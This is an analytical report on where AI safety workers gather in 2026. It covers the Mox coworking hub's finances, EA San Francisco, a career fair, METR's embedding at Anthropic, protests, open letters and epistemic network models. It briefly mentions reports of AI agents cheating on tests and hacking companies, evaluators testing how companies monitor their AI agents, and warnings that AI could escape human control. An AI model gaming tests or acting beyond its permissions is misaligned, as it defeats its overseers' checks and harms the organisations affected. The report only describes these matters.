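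Mox was spending about $130,000 a month and taking in about $100,000. Staff and the building each accounted for 35 to 40 percent of the costs. Its costs came to about $700 a month per member. Lightcone's offices cost roughly $116,000 a month, or at most $1,200 for each person with permanent access. But many of Mox's members came in only occasionally, and it spent about $2,000 a month for each person there on a typical day, though part of that paid for events.

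Donors covered the gap. On 9 March, Manifund launched a $450,000 campaign for Mox with *One year of Mox, and fundraising for year 2* (2026), which reached its target within a week. Mox's managers expected to break even by the end of 2026, although they budgeted about $1.5 million in costs and $1.4 million in income for the whole year.

These figures come from people asking for donations, and some are inconsistent. Mox gave the attendance of one conference on AI and animal welfare as 200 in one version of its appeal and more than 350 in another. It also listed 12 video makers in one version and 8 in the other. These are probably careless errors, since a fundraiser gains little by understating attendance, but they mean the other numbers are approximate too.

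A few of these reports can be checked against event pages. Mox's page for *Models in Moral Mazes*, a talk by researchers on an Anthropic programme, lists 121 people as having gone, and its page for a talk by the Center for AI Safety lists 36. Such counts can include people who signed up but didn't attend, but they confirm that Mox held real events and drew a good crowd for at least one with an AI company connection. The total of 377 events is less informative, because it includes everything from hackathons to fortnightly meetups and would be the same even if the same 40 people came to all of them.

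Joel Becker, a METR researcher, helped to hold a 300-person hackathon at Mox to measure how much AI tools speed up programmers. In a comment on the fundraising page, he estimated a chance of about 50 percent that the hackathon would not have happened without Mox. He also said that the hackathon had turned out not to be very helpful, and that this was METR's fault. Becker disclosed that he lived with Chen and with Mox's director, Rachel Shu.

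The founders' admissions are more reliable than their totals, because the founders had a reason to leave the admissions out. Becker pointed out that Mox held few social events with staff from the big AI companies. Chen agreed that Mox was "falling short on some obvious good things". He explained that the team spent much of its time trying to bring in income, for example by renting offices to ordinary technology startups, and that nobody on it knew the people around the AI companies well.

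Mox's managers listed more problems in their planning notes. They had hoped company employees would use the building on evenings and weekends, but thought they were doing a poor job of attracting them. The building was in a run-down area, too far to walk to from many of the companies, and it housed few AI safety organisations because most were in Berkeley. The managers also asked themselves how much they offered that WeWork didn't.

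People were using the first San Francisco hub's desks and rooms, but its founders said it had not yet done much of what was supposed to make San Francisco better than Berkeley. Becker thought Constellation should move to San Francisco and would become the city's main centre for safety work if it did. Chen agreed, but had gathered from people at Constellation that it was unlikely to move soon, if ever.

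### Mox's finances and the FTX controversy

By autumn 2026 Mox's future was less certain. Austin Chen estimated that Manifund, which runs Mox, had about $400,000 it was free to spend, enough for three to six months. That implies Manifund was using up $67,000 to $133,000 a month across all its projects, though Chen named Mox as the main cause. At the start of the year Mox's deficit was only about $30,000 a month, so it was probably not on its way to breaking even.

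Manifund's reputation had also suffered. In September, *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (Chen and Carol, 2026) announced that "Carol", who had been publishing for Manifund, was Caroline Ellison. Ellison had run Alameda Research, the trading firm through which FTX misused its customers' money. She pleaded guilty to fraud, testified against Bankman-Fried and went to prison. Chen admired her writing and felt indebted to the FTX Future Fund, an early funder of his previous company, Manifold. He also believed that someone who had admitted her crimes and served her sentence should have a chance to contribute.

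Chen called the steps CEA took in response "entirely reasonable", apologised for making its work harder and hoped to regain its trust. On the EA Forum, a commenter who wanted somebody to pitch funders an ambitious plan for San Francisco suggested that it perhaps shouldn't be Mox, given the recent controversies, and mentioned the Ellison hire. The commenter didn't know how much AI company employees cared about it.

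Manifund was also in a legal dispute with FTX's bankruptcy estate over a $500,000 grant from the Future Fund. The grant was for a scheme in which successful traders on Manifold's prediction markets chose charities to support. Manifund had passed most of the money on and offered to return the rest. Chen was considering a large personal donation to help settle the case.

None of this concerned events at Mox, which was still open, and Chen was advertising a two-day gathering there for 20 and 21 November. But Mox had no independent source of money, so trouble at its parent organisation could close it even if the venue was doing well. FTX had now damaged hubs on both sides of the bay.

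### EA San Francisco

The local group Effective Altruism San Francisco (EA SF) holds many of its events at Mox, free of charge. In early 2026 its lead organiser announced that they were moving to Washington to work on policy. In *EA San Francisco Needs a New Lead Organizer*, the organiser predicted that the group would probably go dormant unless someone else took over.

The organiser's biggest problem was competition from other events. On a single evening, someone in San Francisco interested in effective altruism could choose between a robot boxing match, a meetup for readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten and dinner at a shared house. Many people with that interest also had friends in the movement already and didn't need a group to meet people. So the group's events had to be new and good every time, which the organiser suspected was less of a problem in quieter cities.

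The group also struggled to build a core of regulars. Events on AI safety, animal welfare and global health each attracted a different crowd, with little overlap. But many Anthropic employees and a few from OpenAI had come to meetings, although the organiser hadn't made much effort to invite them. A group in most other cities would have no chance of attracting so many people from AI companies.

The organiser was looking for a successor, so they had reason to make the job seem important and easy. They said that whoever took it on would have a large impact because nobody else would do it, and that a minimal version would take about an hour a week, mainly for a monthly burrito lunch in a rooftop park. Their claim that "many" Anthropic employees came is an impression without a number, and attending a meeting doesn't mean that anyone changed jobs or behaved differently at work. The problems they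 reported are more believable, because mentioning them could have put a successor off. But they may not have run groups in the cities they compared with San Francisco, so their account is stronger evidence that competition was hard there than that it was harder than elsewhere.

Someone did take over, so the group didn't go dormant. In a newsletter in early May, EA SF (2026) reported on a coworking day it had just held and advertised a discussion evening. It also listed five other groups' events over the next month or so, including a film night, an AI safety funding talk and a conference on machine consciousness, which supports what the organiser said about competition.

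When a reader asked why nobody had been ready to take over, the organiser replied that plenty of people could have, but their social needs were "already filled". If that is right, San Francisco may have had a reasonably strong private network and a weak public one. People with friends in the field would hardly notice the weakness, but newcomers without them would find it hard to get in, and outsiders judging by public events would not see the private network.

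### The AI safety career fair

The new organiser, Jen Baik, had been coaching people who wanted to work on AI safety, and found that even experienced professionals didn't know how to get into the field. To help such newcomers, she ran a hackathon and then a career fair at Mox in July 2026, paid for by BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. Her retrospective is *AI Safety Career Fair & Builders Summit SF* (2026).

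The hackathon on 18 July borrowed its format from LISA in London and attracted about 65 people, who submitted 34 projects. Baik wanted them to have something to show employers at the fair six days later. She was mainly looking for mid-career people who could run operations or communications, and chose not to cater for the many interested software engineers. She guessed that about 40 percent of those at the fair came from outside effective altruism. Some worked in cybersecurity or on teams that deal with abuse on websites, and a few had flown in.

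In the survey afterwards, 72 percent of respondents reported some positive effect on their plans. For 56 percent this meant new leads or contacts, and only 16 percent were pursuing something they hadn't considered before. Respondents discovered about three organisations that excited them. They preferred meeting people to listening to talks. The fair was the most popular part, followed by one-to-one meetings and the happy hour, which Baik had almost left out because she was too busy.

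Sixteen organisations took part, and the ten that gave feedback rated the event 3.74 out of 5 on average. Baik had put a lot of work into arranging for employers to invite promising candidates to short interviews after the fair, but none did, because they wanted to assess people through their own application systems. She concluded that a fair is less useful to employers who need very specific skills or are already well known.

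Recruiters had told Baik that they struggled to find people with industry experience outside the usual training programmes. One attendee, however, complained that there weren't enough jobs for the people in the room, and that the field asked for generalists and operators but had few openings for them. Both could be right if employers want a rare combination of industry experience and knowledge of AI safety. In that case a bigger event would not create more jobs, though it might help employers find the few suitable people sooner.

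The retrospective is better evidence than Mox's totals, because Baik surveyed both sides and reported what had failed. Still, respondents were grateful guests at a free event, and an exciting new lead can come to nothing. It would be much more informative to know how many had a job in AI safety six months later, compared with similar people who applied and couldn't come. The applicants Baik turned away could form part of that comparison group.

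Almost all of this organising in San Francisco depended on the same few people and organisations. Baik fell ill the day before the hackathon and had to find a replacement through a community group chat. EA SF had no funding of its own, partly because one of the movement's main funds for community projects had frozen its grants. Manifund was paying for Baik's time until about the end of September, Mox supplied the rooms, and Manifund and one of Mox's own programmes had stalls at the fair. The reports from Mox, EA SF and the fair are therefore not independent of one another, because they came from people who worked together, shared a building and hoped for some of the same money.

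### Did METR move closer to the companies?

In the spring, Mox's managers wrote that METR was thinking of moving to San Francisco's financial district, very close to the major AI companies, and they wondered about opening an events space nearby. METR is one of Berkeley's best-known safety groups, so its move would have been a sign that San Francisco was starting to attract such groups from Berkeley.

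In a September job advert for a Chief Information Security Officer, METR required technical staff to work from its Berkeley office three to five days a week. The post paid between $402,048 and $578,583 a year, so a nonprofit competing for specialists in the Bay Area can face very high salaries even if its office is outside San Francisco.

METR has instead begun to embed a few of its researchers inside AI companies. They investigate incidents and test how well the companies monitor their own AI agents, according to METR's August advert for another Berkeley post, *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six people had equipment and workspace in Anthropic's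 offices. METR will publish its risk assessments, although Anthropic can require it to remove some sensitive findings.

Being in the building matters for this work because evaluators need internal tools and documents that Anthropic won't release publicly. With the company's permission, six people got closer to its work than all of METR could have by renting an office nearby in the financial district. The arrangement also cost much less than a move, and the rest of METR stayed near its neighbours in Berkeley.

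Critics already thought METR was too close to the companies. A month before the announcement, Gyges (2026), a hostile critic, argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff and no powers that Anthropic couldn't take away. Gyges also quoted METR's own disclosure that some of its staff had strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it worked from Constellation, which hosted some of those companies' staff. These ties formed while METR was in Berkeley, so some company employees were evidently crossing the bay to work alongside safety researchers. Mox had been struggling to arrange this kind of contact in San Francisco.

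## Arguments about where AI safety people should gather

METR got six people into Anthropic's offices while keeping its own office in Berkeley, so an organisation can work closely with a company without moving its office nearby. Organisers still disagree about where other safety people should gather. Some want to bring them to San Francisco. Others want them to keep some distance from the companies, spread out to more cities, or work in the capitals where governments write AI law. These positions often concern people doing different jobs, so they conflict less than they seem to. But good organisers are scarce, and donors can't pay for offices everywhere.

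### Moving to San Francisco

In *Thoughts on running an office & community space in San Francisco*, Austin Chen, writing as akrolsmir, listed reasons for opening a space in the city. AI companies and startups were there, people were reluctant to cross the bridge, and the EA scene was weaker than London's or New York's. The last reason was "I live in SF!" Founders in Klepper's theory also start companies close to home.

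Organisers in most cities mainly hope to find people who will work in AI safety. Chris, who came second in Chen's essay competition, thinks organisers in San Francisco should also care about the opinions of people who never will, because "the values in the watersupply in SF will impact how AI is built" (quoted by Chen in *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*). Chris adds that the field attracts far more applicants than it used to, so each new recruit is worth less.

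Chris would therefore start with large public talks by speakers people would go out of their way to hear, with free food and a paid marketer. As money and staff allowed, organisers would add a newsletter and an online group, then a conference for beginners with a careers fair, then a course, and finally individual advice. Each addition would give people already involved a next step. Chris estimates that an eight-session course could teach what someone would otherwise learn by attending a talk every few months for 18 months to two years. Chris gives low priority to building a close-knit community because San Francisco's organisers had already found that hard.

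Chen liked the plan and thought Mox was more likely than not to try an introductory conference in 2026. Chen also wrote that the movement had no organisers in San Francisco like Andy Masley, who is known for running the effective altruism group in Washington, and that it would have ten if it took the city's importance seriously.

Jen Baik, who runs EA San Francisco, agreed with much of the plan but had little enthusiasm for carrying it out. A small, friendly group in Chicago had drawn her into effective altruism when she knew nobody else in the city, and she wanted to run something similar. She thought Mox and BlueDot were better placed to attract famous speakers. She also questioned why organisers were so eager to have AI company employees at their events, since she suspected that most of those who came were already worried about AI and doing their best.

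Nobody seems to have answered her, and staff counts support her doubt. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reproduced LinkedIn counts from July 2026 of 10,473 staff at OpenAI and 5,567 at Anthropic. Even if all of them lived in San Francisco, they would be only 2 percent of its residents, and a random audience of 300 would include about six. A talk on AI risk would attract more, but mostly those who already agreed with the speaker. Chris could reply that the aim is to reach the other 294, since staff pick up ideas from friends and neighbours. That is plausible, but nobody has measured whether opinion in the city changes what the companies do.

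In the first-place essay, *If you work in the Animal movement, you need to move*, Itsi Weinstock calls for the animal welfare movement to relocate to San Francisco. Weinstock, who works there for Senterra Funders, a group of animal welfare donors, argues that the city's residents will decide where a great deal of the world's money and attention goes, and that a movement of about 2,000 people can influence them by becoming their friends. Weinstock wants whole organisations to move, though a postscript also allows Washington, China, and perhaps India or Brazil. When announcing the prize, Chen said the argument for relocating also applies to other groups, including the AI safety people in Berkeley.

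Readers of Weinstock's essay asked how living in the same city as AI developers would help animals, and one compared its hype to Sam Bankman-Fried's. Weinstock concedes having no specific job for the people who come. The essay's main evidence is AI safety, which grew from a few scattered researchers into a field with many buildings around the bay. But the best-known of those buildings are in Berkeley, so if gathering made the field faster and better organised, it did so there rather than in San Francisco.

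Chris's biggest worry is that San Francisco organisers tend to leave for work they consider more important. EA San Francisco's previous organiser went to Washington to work on policy. Chris wants to persuade funders to pay more and hire teams, so that the work can survive one person's departure. Five organisers on $200,000 each would cost a million dollars a year, while Mox's whole budget for 2026 is about $1.5 million. But losing an organiser to policy work hurts the city and not necessarily the field, so a funder might reasonably decide not to compete.

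Baik described herself as a bottleneck and wondered whether the group needed a "proper proper" organiser. She was also helping with the Big Tent, a large introductory conference on AI safety, so others were already trying the kind of event Chris wanted. Chris had written the essay in a hurry while ill, and had visited San Francisco many times but never lived there. Chris also worried that AI might advance too fast for the plan to work.

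One commenter on Chris's essay thought the problem was partly social, because staff from different companies seldom mix and some safety people are openly hostile to company staff. The commenter suggested paying one person to get to know people over several years, and judging that person's work by how many of them keep coming back. That would be much cheaper than a programme of public talks, though its success would depend heavily on who was hired.

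### Staying close without becoming dependent

Some people want to be near the companies to oppose them. In its planning notes, Mox listed organising protests and housing an independent think tank among the ways to build a counterweight to the companies. A critic who lives nearby can go to their offices, meet employees who have doubts, and hear about problems early. The risk is that after a few years the critic's friends, partner and donors may all have a stake in the company.

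Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how insular the field has become. Transformer is an AI publication, and its main funder, Coefficient Giving, is one of the article's subjects. Coefficient had given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024, and much of the rest of the field's money came from a small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism. Researchers move between nonprofits, funders and companies. According to the article, nearly every safety researcher in the Bay Area has close friends, colleagues or partners at a leading AI company. The reporter's sources mostly thought that people handled these conflicts of interest in good faith, but outsiders have to take that on trust.

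Anthropic's money will soon make the problem bigger. Its seven founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Early in 2026, when investors valued the company at roughly $380 billion, those pledges were worth about $37.8 billion, nearly ten times what Coefficient had ever given away. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the company went public in November at $1.5 trillion. If the founders' stakes hadn't changed, the pledges would then have been worth around $150 billion. Only part of that will go to AI safety, but even a small part could outweigh every other donor.

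Leaving San Francisco can reduce social pressure on a safety group, but a group that wants financial independence has to find other donors. A group in Ohio that relies on donations from Anthropic's founders depends on the company's success as much as one in San Francisco does.

People who favour staying close to the AI companies reply that doing so hasn't stopped anyone from criticising the companies. Three events in 2026 are relevant, though none is good evidence that critics have to live nearby.

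On 21 March, a group called Stop the AI Race marched from Anthropic's office at 500 Howard Street to OpenAI and xAI. The marchers wanted each chief executive to say whether they would stop developing new frontier models if every other major company credibly did the same. The organiser, Michaël Trazzi, was responding to Anthropic's decision to drop a commitment to pause from its safety policy. Announcing the march two days earlier in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, Trazzi (2026) expected about 140 people. Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, reported "dozens" outside Anthropic, and Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* put the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred.

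Protest is the clearest case for gathering in San Francisco, because a march on an office has to happen at the office. But the marchers needed to be there for only one Saturday afternoon, and one of the speakers, Nate Soares, could get there by train from Berkeley, where he runs MIRI. Even with 13 groups involved, Trazzi expected only about 200 people at the next march, in July, so having the offices nearby had not produced large crowds. Being near the offices doesn't guarantee conversation with employees either. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes an earlier protest outside OpenAI over military uses of AI, where people who were probably employees went in and out, carefully avoiding eye contact.

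On 28 July, staff at the companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development, in case that became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. More than 1,200 employees signed, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Mowshowitz reproduced a count of the signatures on the first evening, by employer:

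| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Anthropic's staff signed at three times OpenAI's rate, although the two companies' headquarters are a couple of miles apart. This is evidence against the idea that living near the safety community makes staff more willing to act. A simpler explanation for the difference is that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety and have hired people who share their concerns. Google DeepMind's lower rate fits the idea that distance matters, because its headquarters are in London, but the counts don't show where anyone lives.

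Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, so it wasn't a revolt. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, were anonymous in a copy of the list that Chen saved that day (akrolsmir 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Soares, who didn't have to worry about an employer at either company, thought the letter was far too mild about the danger. He reached that view in Berkeley, close to both companies.

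Staff have also acted over matters far from the safety community's usual concerns. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an earlier letter urging their companies to refuse the Pentagon's demands over surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, had resigned. He thought both companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. Conversations with safety people may have influenced some of these employees, but they could have learned about the risks at work, and they probably knew more about those risks than most people at Mox.

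The third event was a public attack on Anthropic on 18 November, the day before its shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It also accused Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win over investors and staff. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reported that the Center for AI Safety, which is in San Francisco, organised the statement. So a safety group can work in the same city as Anthropic and still denounce it.

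But the Center's location had little to do with the campaign's strength, which came from the signatories. They included the mathematician Peter Scholze, who works in Germany, and five Harvard professors, one of them the linguist and psychologist Steven Pinker. All of them could sign through a website. More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, according to Hiscott and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center. Anthropic's share sale still raised more than $81 billion, a record. It might have raised more without the statement, but the sale gave little sign that investors were alarmed.

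### Building hubs in more cities

Many people who could do useful safety work will never move to California because they have children at school, a partner with a job, or a mortgage. A 24-year-old can spend three months on a fellowship in Berkeley much more easily than a 45-year-old security engineer in Denver can. Supporters of more hubs propose shared offices in cities with plenty of technical workers but no safety hub, such as Seattle, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and Montreal. These offices would house students, new local groups and remote staff of existing organisations.

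One proposal is to send an experienced founder to a new city for three to six months, with a budget and a local partner who would own the project from the start. Its author, an outsider who started a hub in Lisbon, suggests Seoul as one candidate because Samsung and SK Hynix make many of the memory chips that AI depends on. A critic replied that a good hub needs local knowledge and contacts, so expanding existing support for local organisers would be better.

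Others want the movement to reach people outside the Bay Area for political reasons. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, told Transformer that the movement should train ordinary people to talk about AI in their own communities, instead of sending "strangers from a foreign land". On this view, if safety people all live in San Francisco, they will keep having conversations that most voters can't follow.

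The usual objection is that new hubs weaken the old ones, but whether they do depends on where their members come from. In an office of 100 people in Berkeley, there are 4,950 pairs of people who could meet by chance. If 20 of them leave for a new office in Denver, the number of pairs within the two offices falls to 3,350. If the Denver office instead recruits 20 local people who would never have moved, the number rises to 5,140. New hubs therefore make more sense for people who are settled elsewhere than for people who would otherwise go to Berkeley. Organisers could find out which group they are attracting by asking applicants where they would work if the hub didn't exist.

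Established hubs are hard to leave. In a debate on the EA Forum before FTX's collapse, one participant recalled that MIRI had looked into moving from the Bay Area to Bellingham, a small city in Washington state, to save money, but gave up the plan because the existing community mattered too much. Few safety organisations are big enough to overcome this lock-in, though a very rich donor can partly do so. In 2022 many effective altruists moved temporarily to the Bahamas, where FTX had its headquarters, but that gathering ended when the company failed.

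### Whether a connected community makes more mistakes

Supporters of more hubs also worry about groupthink, and Transformer quotes several people who share this concern. Hendrycks, for instance, blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and certain grantmakers for the enthusiasm about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how AI models work by examining their internal parts. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, admitted it was much easier to hire people he already knew than to vet strangers.

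The philosopher Kevin Zollman built the best-known models of this problem in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) and *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). For example, ten doctors might have to choose between an old treatment that cures 50 percent of patients and a new one that cures either 50.1 or 49.9 percent, without knowing which. Each doctor starts with a random level of confidence in the new treatment. Those who think it is probably better give it to 1,000 patients. The rest use the old one and learn nothing, because they already know its cure rate. Each doctor then looks at their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to, adjusts their confidence by the rules of probability, and chooses again.

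Suppose the new treatment is better. A doctor who tries it on 1,000 patients should expect 501 cures, but will get fewer than 500 about 46 percent of the time. A doctor who was 52 percent confident in the new treatment and sees 485 cures becomes 49 percent confident and goes back to the old one. Once every doctor has gone back, no new evidence arrives, and the group keeps using the worse treatment permanently.

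Connections spread misleading results as efficiently as good evidence. If ten doctors are testing a new treatment and all of them see every result, one unlucky trial lowers everyone's confidence at once. If they are arranged in a ring and each sees only two neighbours' results, some will probably keep testing the treatment long enough for better evidence to come in. In Zollman's simulations, fully connected groups settled on an answer sooner than rings but were right less often.

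Zollman's real-life example was stomach ulcers. A large 1954 study of stomach tissue found no bacteria, and most doctors gave up the idea that bacteria caused ulcers. The study was wrong, and two Australian researchers revived the idea about 30 years later. If fewer doctors had read the study, somebody might have kept looking for the bacteria.

In the 2010 paper, Zollman found that stubbornness can help a group in the same way as poor communication. Scientists who start out strongly convinced of different things keep testing different methods even when they all see the same results, and a well-connected group then does better than a badly connected one. If they are both stubborn and badly connected, they can take far too long to agree.

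*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) showed that sparse groups have an advantage only when the group is small, the trials are small, and the two options are almost equally good. If the new treatment in the example cured 55 percent of patients, a trial of 1,000 would give fewer than 500 cures less than once in a thousand times, so misleading results would hardly ever spread. Experiments with real people don't clearly favour sparse groups either. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts asked groups of 16 volunteers to search a map for imaginary oil. The better-connected groups did better, even though the researchers had designed a problem that should have favoured sparser ones.

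AI safety probably resembles the hard case more than the easy one. Researchers can't run a thousand trials of a safety method on an AI system far more capable than today's, so a few ambiguous results may decide which methods get money. But in these models, researchers are connected if they see each other's results, wherever they live. A researcher in Denver reads the same LessWrong posts as one in Berkeley, often on the same day. New hubs would make the field less uniform only if they brought in people with different beliefs or different funders. Supporters of new hubs point out that the British and Bay Area communities already have different priorities, but the British one has a government institute and different employers, and a Denver office paid for by the usual donors would have neither.

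A related model applies to safety researchers' relations with AI companies. Bennett Holman and Bruner added one member to Zollman's group who never changed their mind and whose results always leaned the same way. The honest members could never settle on the truth unless they could choose whom to trust. The biased member's results resemble research that a company vets before publication. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its dangers. If so, safety researchers who learn mainly from company staff should allow for that bias, wherever they live.

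### Going where governments make law

Some people argue that more of the AI safety community should be based near governments, because a law can bind every company in a country, while persuading Anthropic's staff affects only Anthropic. They would send more people to Washington, London, Sacramento (California's capital), and Brussels, where the European Union's AI Office oversees the most capable models.

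There is certainly work to do in those places. In 2026 two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that the bill would give the government's centre for testing AI models $100 million a year and require companies to be open about their safety practices, much as California and New York already do. The safety community disagreed about whether the bill was good enough. Somebody has to read the whole draft and tell congressional staff which clauses would work, and they can do that much better if they already know the staff.

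State legislatures have moved faster than Congress on frontier AI safety. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), issued by the lead sponsors of what they called the three strongest state laws, cites recent reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies. The New York sponsors work across the country from OpenAI and Anthropic, so legislators can evidently learn about an incident without living near the people responsible.

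Even pressure that starts in San Francisco is often aimed at a government. "Pacing the Frontier" was addressed to Washington. After Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had called for government intervention, Trazzi's group planned a march to City Hall. In a later entry in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, Trazzi asked company employees to join in calling on the mayor and the Board of Supervisors to declare an AI emergency and halt frontier model development in the city. Cambridge took a similar step in 1976 with its moratorium on some genetic engineering, but it could inspect the laboratories where the work happened. San Francisco's AI companies train their models mostly on computers elsewhere, so a city ban might only move some employees out of the city.

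The objection to concentrating on capitals is that the safety community is weak there. Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million. The community's ties to effective altruism also make some politicians suspicious. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that safety arguments will never outweigh the industry's money unless the community allies with voters who have other worries about AI, such as jobs and data centres. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears that such an alliance would stop campaigning on the risk of human extinction, which ranks last among the public's concerns about AI.

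Their disagreement affects where people should go. If McCoy is right, the field needs organisers in places like Ohio as well as lobbyists in Washington. If Leicht is right, it needs a fairly small number of credible experts with access to officials. Access doesn't always require moving to Washington. In February, Senator Bernie Sanders met Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky at MIRI's offices in Berkeley, though few AI safety groups can expect such a visit. The scientists at Asilomar wrote most of what became the government's rules without working in Washington, but they led the profession that the rules would govern, and AI safety groups don't.

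The Bay Area is a reasonable base for work on California law, since Sacramento is about 90 miles from San Francisco. Somebody who works in Berkeley can testify at a hearing and return the same day. For policy work in Washington or Brussels, a specialist probably has to live in that city.

### Which gains survive without customers

Economists group the gains from clustering into sharing, matching and learning. They developed these categories for companies, and a field funded by grants gains a different amount from each than companies do.

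**Sharing.** Safety groups can share offices, event spaces and advisers who understand nonprofits, much as companies share similar services. But a hundred people are enough to fill an office, and many cities could find a hundred, so sharing is a reason to gather somewhere and only a weak reason to pick San Francisco. High costs also hurt a charity more than a company. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year in Pittsburgh and $300,000 in the Bay Area, a $1.2 million grant would pay for six researchers for a year in Pittsburgh or four in the Bay Area, and the four would each have to achieve 50 percent more to make up the difference. A company whose staff became that productive could pay the higher rents out of its sales. A charity would have to convince a donor that its staff were more productive, usually without anything like a sales figure as evidence.

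The matching benefits of a cluster carry over to AI safety for workers, but less well for employers. Workers in any big cluster can change jobs without moving. But Duranton and Puga's example, in which one firm hires when its neighbour fails, assumes that the two firms' fortunes are independent. Safety groups often share a few funders, so when a funder disappears, as FTX did, several neighbouring groups may lose money in the same month and none of them will be hiring.

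Employers gain less, since AI companies can outbid them for the best candidates. It isn't obvious that more junior applicants would help. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and Transformer reports that getting in is now nearly as hard as getting into Harvard. Matching charities with donors may be more useful. Much of the new money will belong to people who work at Anthropic, many of them in San Francisco, and donors are more likely to support people they have met. This helps fundraisers in the city, but it also brings the dependence that critics worry about.

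**Learning** is the gain that depends least on having anything to sell, because a safety researcher can pick up a better method over lunch as easily as an engineer can. But the coworking and Paris studies suggest that people learn this way mainly from others in the same building, so a researcher can do it in Berkeley or London if there are enough good colleagues there. San Francisco's special attraction is the staff of the AI companies, but confidentiality agreements cover their most valuable knowledge, which is why METR needed Anthropic's permission to see its internal tools.

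The main reason Chris and Weinstock give for choosing San Francisco is influence, which is missing from the economists' list of reasons to cluster. A chip company doesn't open an office near its rivals to make them more cautious, so there is no body of research on how well that works or over what distance. The nearest precedent is Cambridge, where the critics of genetic engineering got binding rules from the city council rather than by persuading the scientists.
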